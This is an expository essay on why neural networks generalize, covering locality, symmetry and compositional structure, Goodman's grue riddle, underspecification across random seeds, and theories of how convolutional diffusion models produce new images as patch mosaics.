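# What structure-of-data explanations predict about AI generalization beyond training distributions

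## What does it mean to explain a network's success by the structure of its data?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Networks are useful because they also give good outputs for inputs outside that collection. For example, a network trained on enough labelled photographs can usually label a new one. A structure-of-data explanation attributes this success to regularities in data such as photographs and sentences. These regularities are mostly locality, symmetry and compositional structure, and the network exploits them. If the explanation is right, it should also predict other things, such as how networks behave on unfamiliar inputs and whether separately trained networks form the same concepts.

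A network's success needs explaining because any dataset covers so little of the space of possible inputs. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, consider greyscale images of a million pixels, where each pixel has one of 256 shades. There are $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ such images, and a rule for telling cats from dogs could in principle give each image its own probability of showing a cat. Writing down one arbitrary rule like this would take far more numbers than the universe has atoms (about $10^{78}$), yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters can tell cats from dogs. The space of possible text is also vast. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about $10^{94}$ strings of twenty words, nearly all of them gibberish.

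Similar inputs usually have similar answers, but this alone does not explain a network's success. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025), a doctoral thesis in physics, gives the standard calculation. In practice, a network's error on new examples falls roughly as $P^{-\beta}$, where $P$ is the number of training examples. If we know only that the correct answer changes gradually as the input changes, then $\beta$ can be no larger than about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of values that make up an input. Halving the error then takes $2^d$ times as many examples, or about $10^{30}$ times as many for a tiny image with $d = 100$. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality. Real networks plainly need far fewer examples than this, so real data must have structure beyond gradual change.

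"New examples" has a narrow meaning in this theory. A model's training examples come from the training distribution, a probability distribution that makes some inputs common and others rare. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, state the usual assumption that training and test examples are independent samples from the same unknown distribution. For a network trained on holiday photos, a holiday photo of a cat is new in this sense if it was not in the training set. A chest X-ray is new to that network in a much stronger sense, because it is an out-of-distribution input, which the training distribution would never or almost never produce.

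Even within the training distribution, examples alone do not determine what a network should do on new inputs, because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples and differ elsewhere. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of these functions over another that fits equally well. The term goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes his 1980 definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the training examples. Inductive biases include a preference for smooth curves over jagged ones and a network design in which distant pixels cannot interact until a late stage.

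The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no bias is best for every problem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version small enough to check by hand. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories. A learner that always predicts "tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one. All 128 possible learners have this same tally, though over different histories, so each is wrong half the time on average, the same as a coin flip. In the 1990s, Wolpert and Schaffer proved general versions of the result. They showed that if all possible ways of labelling the inputs count equally, every learner has an expected error of one half on examples it has not seen.

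The argument depends mostly on the phrase "count equally". Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that giving every history the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since past mornings then carry no information about the next one. The argument still supports a more modest lesson, that every procedure for drawing conclusions from data needs an inductive bias, and that the bias helps only where it matches the problem. This is why researchers are interested in what real problems are like.

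Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured how far a computer can compress real datasets. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more, yet the researchers used trained networks to greatly compress the labels in ordinary image collections and tables of figures. They also reshaped tables on subjects such as airline delays into pictures and fed them to networks designed for vision. These networks still generalized, although such tables have no spatial layout. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the no free lunch theorem, which concerns whole problems on which a learner does badly, from out-of-distribution failure, which can happen on a problem that the network has otherwise learned very well.

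### Locality, symmetry and compositional structure

Compressibility is a loose notion. Structure-of-data explanations name more specific regularities.

Locality means that each part of an output depends mainly on nearby parts of the input. Whether the outline of a cat's ear passes through a given pixel depends on the pixels around it and hardly at all on the far corner of the picture. In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. Distant parts of the input can matter too, since a verb may have to agree with a subject fifteen words back.

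A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the correct answer unchanged, or changes it in a known way. If a photo of a cat is shifted ten pixels to the left, it still shows a cat. A function $f$ is invariant to shifts if $f(g \cdot x) = f(x)$ for every shift $g$ and every image $x$. If the task is instead to mark which pixels belong to the cat, the marked region should shift with the cat. A function that behaves this way is equivariant, meaning that $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$. Language has symmetries as well. If the names are swapped throughout a short story about Anna and Maria, the answer to "Was the door locked?" stays the same, and the answer to "Who locked it?" switches from one name to the other. The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that a symmetry's transformations can turn it into. All the shifted copies of the cat photo form one orbit, and the two versions of the story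 form another.

The symmetries that matter in an image depend on the task. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mirror images. A tissue sample may lie either way up under the microscope, so flipping the picture should make no difference, but flipping a road sign can change what it means.

Data or tasks have compositional structure when they consist of reusable parts put together by fixed rules, often at several levels. In an image, edges make up textures and outlines, which make up ears and paws, which make up cats. In text, letters make up words, and words make up phrases and sentences. This structure can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. For instance, 100 adjectives and 1,000 nouns make 100,000 two-word phrases, but someone who knows the 1,100 words and the rule for joining them doesn't need to see every phrase.

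### Where the explanation comes from

Lin and colleagues proposed the physics version in 2016. They argued that neural networks of feasible size can represent only a minute fraction of all possible functions, that physical processes produce only a minute fraction of all possible data, and that the two fractions largely coincide. Their microphone example shows how much each regularity reduces the count of numbers needed to specify the probability of every possible recording of $n$ successive air pressures. With no assumptions, there is no limit. If the logarithm of the probability is a quadratic function of the pressures, $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ numbers suffice. If each pressure also interacts directly only with its neighbours in time (locality), $2n$ suffice. If the same rule also applies at every moment (symmetry), three suffice. For a thousand readings, the count drops from 501,501 to 2,000 to 3.

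Lin and colleagues explained depth, the stacking of many layers, by how data are generated. An image of a cat results from a chain of fairly simple steps. The kind of animal determines a range of colours and postures, these determine a view from some angle, and the background is added last. A network with several layers can undo these steps one at a time. They cautioned that locality has to be checked case by case, and that scrambling local variables or leaving some unrecorded can make a simple distribution complicated. Their argument also concerns what a network of modest size could represent and does not address what training will find.

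Poggio, a theorist of learning and vision, worked with colleagues on the compositional side of the argument in the same period. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, considered functions of functions. Their example has eight variables and the shape of a tree, much like a knockout tournament: four constituent functions each take a pair of neighbouring variables, two more each take a pair of those four results, and a last one combines the two that remain. Cut down to four variables, the formula would be

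$$f = r\big(p(x_1,x_2),\,q(x_3,x_4)\big).$$

Each constituent takes only two inputs, however many variables $f$ has. To approximate a general function of $n$ variables to within $\epsilon$, a network with a single hidden layer needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-n/m}$ units, where $m$ measures how smooth the function is. A deep network whose connections match the tree above needs only about $(n-1)\,\epsilon^{-2/m}$. With eight variables, $m = 1$ and an error of 0.1, the single-layer network needs a hundred million units and the deep network needs 700, ignoring constants. Poggio and colleagues attributed this advantage to locality, meaning that each constituent has few inputs. Reusing the same constituent in several places also helps, but the exponential reduction in units does not depend on it.

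A later paper from the same school claims much wider scope. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, show that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently breaks down into constituent functions that each take few inputs, and they conclude that practically all current learning problems have this form. The property may be too common to explain why networks succeed. Encryption with a fixed key is efficient to compute, for example, but a learner finds no usable pattern in the output of good encryption. If learnable and unlearnable tasks both have the property, it cannot be what makes a task learnable. The paper lists learnability among the open questions.

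Bronstein and colleagues focus on symmetry. In 1872 the mathematician Felix Klein proposed classifying geometries by the transformations that leave their properties unchanged, and Bronstein and colleagues derived the main network designs of their time from symmetries in a similar way. They treat structure largely as a guide for engineers, who can identify the symmetries of a task and then choose a network that respects them.

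None of this earlier work measured how much each kind of structure contributes to the speed of learning, and that is where Favero's thesis comes in. Part of it treats an idealized case, extremely wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training. Here locality alone removes the curse. When the correct answer is a sum of contributions from small patches, and the network looks at patches at least that large, the exponent $\beta$ depends on the size of the patch and no longer on the size of the image. Building in symmetry under shifts leaves the exponent where it was. Earlier results that Favero reviews point the same way: respecting a symmetry typically reduces the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the number of transformations, so a thousand equivalent shifts are worth a factor of a thousand, which is welcome but small beside $10^{30}$. (Some very large families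 of transformations, such as reorderings, can do much better.)

However, when the answer depends on the whole input through a hierarchy of several levels of composition, the number of examples the idealized networks need again grows exponentially, even if their layout matches the hierarchy exactly. Favero therefore studies networks that form new features as they train, and artificial grammars such as the random hierarchy model, where the number of examples needed grows far more slowly.

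Some researchers instead credit the learner's bias toward simple functions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) attributes good generalization to flexible models with a soft preference for simpler solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to its success on new data.

### Built-in structure and learned structure

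A network can come to respect a regularity in two ways, which lead to different predictions. The designer may build it in. For example, a convolutional network slides the same small filter over every position in an image, so its filtering layers are local and shift-equivariant whatever weights the filters learn. A network with no such constraint may instead learn the regularity from its examples.

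Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, observed the latter in a small network in which every hidden neuron connects to every pixel. They trained it to tell apart two classes of artificial image, one varying more rapidly across space than the other. By the time it reached over 98% accuracy, about half of its 100 hidden neurons had each come to respond to a single small region. In further runs, such regions together covered the whole input, and they closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network that had learned the same task. Ingrosso and Goldt then repeated the training on blurrier images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels but without the sharp edges. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no local neurons appeared. Whether a network learns locality can therefore depend on fairly subtle statistics of the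 data, and a good test score is poor evidence that it has done so.

Built-in and learned symmetry differ considerably on inputs outside the training distribution. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, stress that symmetry built into the architecture holds exactly even there, because it follows from the network's arithmetic and not from the examples. This guarantees that the network is consistent, but it can still be wrong. An invariant network that mistakes a cat for a dog will make the same mistake on every version of that image produced by the symmetry's transformations. Learned symmetry is approximate, and how far it extends has to be tested. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, tested a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on three-dimensional shapes.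 It learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of size fairly readily from transformed copies of the training shapes, but it struggled with transformations that distort angles, even when it had many more copies to learn from.

Practitioners have moved somewhat towards letting networks learn structure from data instead of building it in. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had rotational symmetry built in, but the developers of AlphaFold 3 left it out because they found they did not need it. Lippmann and Hamprecht say the evidence about which approach works better is conflicting. Transformers do retain one exact symmetry, since they treat their inputs as an unordered set unless information about position is added, but a language model has to learn most of what it knows about the structure of language from text. A forecast about such a model therefore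 needs evidence about what the network learned, as well as a description of the regularities in its data.

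## Why would success on familiar data say anything about unfamiliar data?

A good score on the training distribution is a fact about familiar inputs. Getting from there to a prediction about out-of-distribution inputs takes an argument, and the one behind structure-of-data explanations has four premises:

1. The correct answers have a structure S, such as a symmetry.
2. The network succeeds because it uses S.
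3. S fixes the answers on new inputs, given the answers on old ones.
4. S still holds where people use the network.

If all four are true, the network will be right on the new inputs. Each can be false, and the resulting failures look different.

If the correct answers lack a structure that a network relies on, the network will usually make mistakes on familiar inputs too. For instance, a network built to ignore mirror flips will confuse "turn left" signs with "turn right" signs, and an ordinary test on road scenes should show these errors.

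A network may also succeed by some means other than S. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had put around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicts cancer in such a dataset, but it will be missing if the network is used before a doctor has examined the patient. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on planetary orbits, and it predicted them almost perfectly without learning Newton's law of gravitation.

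The premise that S fixes the new answers can fail even when nothing else is wrong. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with standard equations, then fitted the same equations to the early case counts. The two unknowns are the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average time $D$ a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the early counts determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ per day with $D = 4$ days gives a growth rate of 0.25 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.35$ with $D = 10$. The first pair implies that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 36%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs that fitted the early data equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The value of $D$ at which the fitting procedure started determined the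 forecast.

Finally, S may stop holding. A network that correctly learns from French roads that traffic keeps to the right will be wrong in Britain.

### An even or an odd rule

A smaller example shows the problem with the third premise. Suppose a learner sees only positive values of $x$, and the answers for 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 4 and 9. The rule $x^2$ fits, and so does $x|x|$, which is $x$ times its absolute value. But at $x = -2$, the first gives 4 and the second gives $-4$.

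The rule $x^2$ is even, meaning that $f(-x) = f(x)$, so it is invariant to a change of sign. The rule $x|x|$ is odd, meaning that $f(-x) = -f(x)$, so it is equivariant. Both occur in physics. A moving car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed and is the same in either direction, while air resistance at high speed also grows with the square but reverses direction when the car does. Positive examples can't determine which kind of rule applies, however many there are, so the choice depends on the learner's inductive bias. A strong preference for smooth curves would favour $x^2$, because the curvature of $x|x|$ jumps at zero, and this would be right for kinetic energy but wrong for air resistance.

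Real networks may well give neither answer. Many are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. According to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), simple ReLU networks continue in a nearly straight line almost immediately outside their training range, so they fail to extrapolate quadratic functions. If the line keeps the slope that the curve has at the edge of the data, a network trained on values from 1 to 3 will output $-5$ at $x = -2$, and one trained on values from 0 to 3 will output 0. Networks built from tanh units, which flatten out for large inputs, instead level off towards a constant, as experiments in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) show. The output at $-2$ therefore depends on the type of unit an engineer chose, which has nothing to do with energy or air resistance.

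### Three kinds of new input

S helps more with some new inputs than with others. Some are transformed versions of familiar things, such as a known cat photo shifted to the left, and a symmetry carries the old answer over to the new input. Others are new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who has seen red triangles and blue squares, and who knows how colour words and shape words combine, can pick out a red square. A third kind involves new parts or new laws. A word that appears nowhere in the training text has no old answer to carry over, and S no longer holds on a planet with different gravity.

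A structure-of-data explanation therefore predicts success only on transformations and recombinations, and only if the network has learned the relevant symmetry or rule of combination. It makes no prediction about data with new parts or new laws. The network might still guess right on such data, but that would not be evidence for the explanation.

The sorting depends on S as well as on the inputs. If the rule is known to be even, $-2$ is a transformed version of 2; otherwise it is new. Many inputs are also mixtures. A chest X-ray shown to a network trained on holiday photos contains familiar edges and textures, along with organs absent from its training data.

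Familiar data can indirectly determine the answer to an unfamiliar case. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) uses a cellular automaton, a row of on-or-off cells that change together by a fixed rule. Here, a cell will be on at the next step if an odd number of cells are on among itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and changing any one cell reverses the answer, so a learner that copied its answer from the most similar patterns would always give the wrong answer for a pattern left out of training. Small transformers could still infer the missing answer from indirect evidence, although for two of the eight patterns some training runs produced a different but consistent rule.

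### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a general form of the objection to the third premise in 1946. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a gemologist who has examined many emeralds before some time $t$ and found them all green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before $t$, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is then both green and grue. The same evidence seems to support two predictions about the next emerald examined after $t$: that it will be green, and that it will be grue, which for that emerald means blue.

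Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial because its definition mentions one. Goodman showed this with a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word that depends on a date. The two vocabularies mirror each other exactly, so no formal feature of the words shows which of them to use for prediction.

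*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) turns the riddle into a machine-learning problem. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel is always red. These photos fit the intended rule just as well as they fit a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. The two rules are about equally easy for a network to represent. Nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule, but the theory of learning from a single distribution cannot explain why it wouldn't.

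Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have made many successful predictions using "green" and almost none using "grue", and when two hypotheses have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched words wins. This describes what people do but gives little reason to expect the habit to keep working, and *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (Kahane, 1965) argues that entrenchment fails as a solution. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that researchers often defend an inductive bias in the same way, by its past successes. But trusting a bias because it has worked before is itself an inference from seen cases to unseen ones. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) retells a joke about a people who believe that the future won't resemble the past. The belief has made them miserable, but they keep it because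 it has always failed before, which by their own reasoning means it should work next time.

Another reply appeals to natural kinds, groupings that exist in the world independently of language. On this view, green things form such a grouping but grue things do not. The philosopher W. V. Quine added that evolution could explain why people notice the right groupings, since creatures that sorted things badly would have predicted badly and left fewer descendants. Structure-of-data explanations also rely on the idea that some descriptions fit the world better than others, but neural networks have no such evolutionary history. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that networks respond to some features that people find incomprehensible, and asks whether these might be a different starting point for science.

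Aaronson and colleagues propose sparsity, a preference for rules that depend on few features. To predict an emerald's colour, "green" needs only the kind of stone, but "grue" also needs the date. Their main theorem concerns a true rule and a learned rule that each use at most $k$ out of $n$ features. Ignoring some smaller factors, suppose the learned rule fits about

$$\frac{d + k\log n}{\epsilon}$$

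training examples, where $d$ measures how flexible the rules are once the features have been chosen. Then with high probability its error rate is at most $\epsilon$, both on the training distribution and on every other distribution in which the features used by either rule are distributed as before. Everything else about the inputs may change completely. Searching through more features is also cheap, since going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles $k \log n$.

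The guarantee depends on which features the learned rule uses. If the network has learned the rule that reverses its answers for a yellow pixel, the theorem gives no guarantee for inputs that contain one. The number of features also depends on how one describes the inputs, so Goodman's problem returns. If a basic feature is "an emerald before $t$ or a sapphire afterwards", then "grue" needs one feature and "green" needs two. Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem so that rotating the coordinates of the input makes no difference, but Goodman's change of vocabulary is not a rotation, so they have to assume that the world comes divided into suitable features.

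Their experiment suggests that the preference is still useful. They trained simple models on census data from California to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000, then tested them on Texas. A penalty during training controlled how many of the 711 columns each model used. With about 100 columns, the models were 87.5% accurate on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700, they were 87.6% accurate on the Californians but only 77.3% on the Texans. The number of columns can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy in Texas fell by more than five percentage points between models with about 672 columns and models with about 702. A weaker penalty lets models use more columns, but it also allows larger weights, which may have caused some of the drop.

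### Equal scores, different behaviour

The models with 100 and 700 columns look equally good if judged only by their Californian scores. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification, meaning that a training procedure could return many different models that score equally well on the training distribution. They contrasted it with cases like the surgical ink, where a model must use a misleading clue to get the best possible score on the training data. In those cases, two networks trained in the same way should share the same defect, whereas under underspecification they can differ.

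D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by training 50 copies of a standard image network, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary test photos, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, they averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On a set of photos showing objects in varied settings and positions, any two copies disagreed about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time on ordinary photos of the same types of object. The seed mattered, but much less than the pixelation, which lowered average accuracy by 56 points, and most of that drop was common to all the copies.

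The seed can matter far more in simpler tasks. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted every training string equally well: that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones, and that the brackets are properly nested, as in `(())`. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. They were then tested on strings such as `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. Many models consistently followed the counting rule, and many others followed the nesting rule. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, but those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed.

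A few one-layer models instead used only the first bracket to classify the unfamiliar strings. They could not have been doing this on familiar strings, where it gets half of the negative examples wrong. A network may therefore use S on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, which the four-premise argument does not yet rule out. Its second premise has to cover both kinds of input.

The bracket experiment also complicates the idea that networks simply prefer the simplest rule. Weight decay, a common method that discourages large weights, pushed two-layer models towards nesting but one-layer and three-layer models towards counting. Which rule counts as simple seems to depend on the network. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that identifying a simplicity bias is only the start of an explanation of why networks generalize. Li and colleagues could still usually use a model's internal activity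 on familiar strings alone to predict which rule it would follow, even where the activity they examined did not produce the behaviour.

Experiments with English give similar results. To turn "The dog that can bark is asleep" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb would move "can" instead. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained six-layer models on one mixture of sentences and tested them on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Most of the models scored 100% and others scored 0%, though they differed only in their random seed.

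These tasks are designed to leave two rules open, and success on familiar data is often a better guide when the data are ordinary. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that accuracy on familiar and on shifted data rises together, nearly in a straight line, across many image models and several kinds of shift, though with clear exceptions. This is compatible with the ResNet-50 results, since a trend across good and bad models is little help in predicting how 50 copies with almost identical scores on familiar data will differ on shifted data. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, the seed affected scores only slightly more on shifted data than on familiar data. Excluding two datasets with small test groups, the average standard deviation was 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data. One likely reason is that each dataset includes training examples from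 several sources, such as different hospitals, which eliminates many rules that work for only one source. In the even-or-odd example, a single negative $x$ in the training data would do the same.

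## What does locality predict about outputs unlike anything in the training data?

Image generators are a good test for structure-of-data explanations because people use them to make pictures that are not in the training data. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) assumed that a convolutional image generator is local and equivariant to shifts, and that it otherwise does its training task as well as possible. From these assumptions, they derived a formula that uses the training images to predict which picture a trained network will make from a given grid of random noise. The formula predicts new pictures well, including some of their mistakes.

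### Why a perfect learner would only copy

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program takes an image $x$, multiplies its pixel values by a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and adds random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each pixel. The model learns to estimate $x$ from the noisy image $y$, at every noise level from slight graininess to pure static. To generate a picture, the program starts from static, moves the pixels a short way towards the model's estimate, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels until the picture is clean.

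The estimate $\hat{x}(y)$ determines the score function, which gives the direction in which a small change to $y$ would raise its log-probability fastest:

$$\nabla \log p(y) = \frac{a\,\hat{x}(y) - y}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of noisy images at the current noise level. Following the exact score reverses the noising process, turning static into samples from the distribution the program started with.

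With a finite training set, that distribution contains the training images and nothing else. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then a weighted average of the training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\hat{x}(y) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y - a x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose $y$ is at a squared distance of 1 from one shrunken training image and 3 from another. The nearer image has about 1.1 times the weight of the other when $\sigma^2$ is 10, and about 22,000 times the weight when $\sigma^2$ is 0.1. Each step towards the nearer image increases that image's weight at the next step, so the process soon reproduces a single training image.

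A network that learned its task perfectly would therefore never produce anything new. Real diffusion models do produce new outputs, so they must fall short of the optimum in a way that lets them do so.

### What equivariance and locality change

Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate a network can make if it is equivariant, local or both. Equivariance alone changes little. The weighted average now runs over every shifted copy of every training image, so the network can produce any of these copies but nothing else.

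Locality has a larger effect. If the output at pixel $q$ can depend only on a window $\Omega_q$ of the noisy image around $q$, then each pixel gets its own set of weights:

$$\hat{x}(y)_q = \sum_i w_{i,q}\,x_{i,q}, \qquad w_{i,q} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y_{\Omega_q} - a\,x_{i,\Omega_q}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The top left of the picture may now come from one training image and the bottom right from another, but each pixel must still take its value from the same position in some training image.

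With both constraints, that restriction disappears too. The sum runs over every window-sized patch $u$ from anywhere in any training image, and $u_0$ is the pixel at the centre of the patch:

$$\hat{x}(y)_q = \sum_u w_{u,q}\,u_0, \qquad w_{u,q} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y_{\Omega_q} - a\,u\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Kamb and Ganguli proved that, if the process converges, each pixel in the finished picture has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that most resembles the area around that pixel. They call such a picture a locally consistent patch mosaic.

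A small example shows the effect of each constraint. In it, the only training "image" is the string AABB, written around a ring so that the last letter is next to the first, and each window contains a letter and its right-hand neighbour.

| Constraints | Possible outputs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None (perfect learner) | AABB | 1 |
| Equivariance | AABB, ABBA, BBAA, BAAB | 4 |
| Locality | AABB | 1 |
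| Both | every string of four As and Bs | 16 |

Locality alone produces no new strings here because there is only one training string, so each position has only one letter to copy. With both constraints, any string of As and Bs is possible, because the training ring contains every possible pair of neighbours (AA, AB, BB and BA).

Four of the 16 strings are shifted copies of the original. Two more, ABAB and BABA, are new but still have two As and two Bs. The other ten, such as AAAB, have the wrong number of each letter. You can't count the As on the whole ring from a two-letter window, just as you can't count the legs on a pair of trousers from a window a few pixels wide.

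Locality alone can also produce new images when there is more than one training image. Kamb and Ganguli use the example of one all-black and one all-white image. If the two images are instead strings on a ring of 20 cells, with windows of three cells, an output is consistent when every cell matches at least one of its neighbours. These two training strings allow 15,126 different outputs.

Whether such recombination is a mistake depends on the data. If the parts of a picture vary independently, a local learner may lose nothing by being local. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) proves that for one class of compositional distributions, the exact score at each pixel depends only on limited subsets of the other pixels and of the conditions placed on the image.

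### How well the formula predicts real networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a U-Net, on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), small photos of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) and celebrity faces (CelebA). They gave the formula and each trained network the same random noise and compared the outputs pixel by pixel using $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average pixel value. For the best-predicted network on each dataset, the median $r^2$ was between 0.94 and 0.96. A breakdown by network gives somewhat lower medians, down to 0.89.

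The formula needs only the size of the window at each stage of generation from the trained network. Kamb and Ganguli found that the window starts large and shrinks to less than about five pixels near the end. This explains the extra limbs that image generators are known for drawing. Kamb and Ganguli's clothing networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same garments from the same static. By the time fine details form, the windows are too small for one leg to affect whether another appears a few pixels away.

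For the U-Net trained on CelebA faces, the formula with locality alone predicted outputs better than the formula with both constraints, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every CelebA picture, so using a pixel's position helps a network. The U-Net can do this because its windows can cover the whole image, whereas the ResNet's are at most 17 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. Networks can also get some information about position from the blank border that engineers usually add around an image. When Kamb and Ganguli removed this cue by joining opposite edges of the image, networks trained on digits produced images that looked more like texture.

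Many image generators also contain attention layers, which violate the theory's main assumption by letting distant parts of an image interact directly. Kamb and Ganguli tried the unmodified formula on a U-Net with attention that someone else had trained on CIFAR10. The formula's median $r^2$ was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect learner. Many of the network's images looked like the formula's mosaic with a recognizable object carved out of it. The theory does not explain how attention does this.

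Locality and symmetry can yield predictions even without a list of training patches. In *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, Neogi and Iqbal (2026) used a method from physics that describes large-scale behaviour without knowledge of the small-scale details. They showed that locality and enough symmetry in the data leave only a few possible terms in the equation for how the image changes early in generation. The equation predicts that correlations between distant pixels spread much as heat does. This prediction matched the behaviour of small networks trained on a toy grid and on MNIST.

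### Does the locality come from the network or the data?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the convolutional design. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that it comes from the training images. They point out that transformers also generate new images, although nothing in their design makes them local, and that even a U-Net can usually use the whole image.

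Their alternative starts from the best *linear* way to remove noise, known as the Wiener filter. It splits an image into principal components, which are patterns of pixels that tend to vary together across the dataset. If a component has variance $\lambda^2$, the filter multiplies it by

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2 + \sigma^2}$$

and then rescales the result. When the noise variance is 1, a component with variance 100 keeps 99% of its strength and one with variance 0.01 keeps about 1%. In varied photographs, the components with high variance are broad and smooth because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Keeping only these components amounts to averaging each pixel with its neighbours. As the noise falls, finer components survive and the averaging area shrinks, much like the windows that Kamb and Ganguli measured. Nothing in this calculation refers to a neural network.

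Lukoianov and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how much each output pixel of a trained network changes when each input pixel changes. On CIFAR10, a U-Net and a transformer had similar sensitivity patterns, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. On centred faces, the patterns were not local, and an output pixel near one eye could depend on input pixels around the other. In their most direct experiment, they added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every CIFAR10 image and trained a new U-Net. At low noise levels, its sensitivity pattern took on the shape of the W. The architecture was the same, so the change must have come from the data.

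They also dropped equivariance from Kamb and Ganguli's formula and replaced its square windows with windows calculated from pixel correlations. For a U-Net on CIFAR10, this raised $r^2$ from 0.30 to 0.59. The plain Wiener filter scored 0.41, and a second U-Net trained from a different random start scored 0.85. These figures are far below Kamb and Ganguli's own, but the two studies used different networks and procedures, so only comparisons within each study are very informative.

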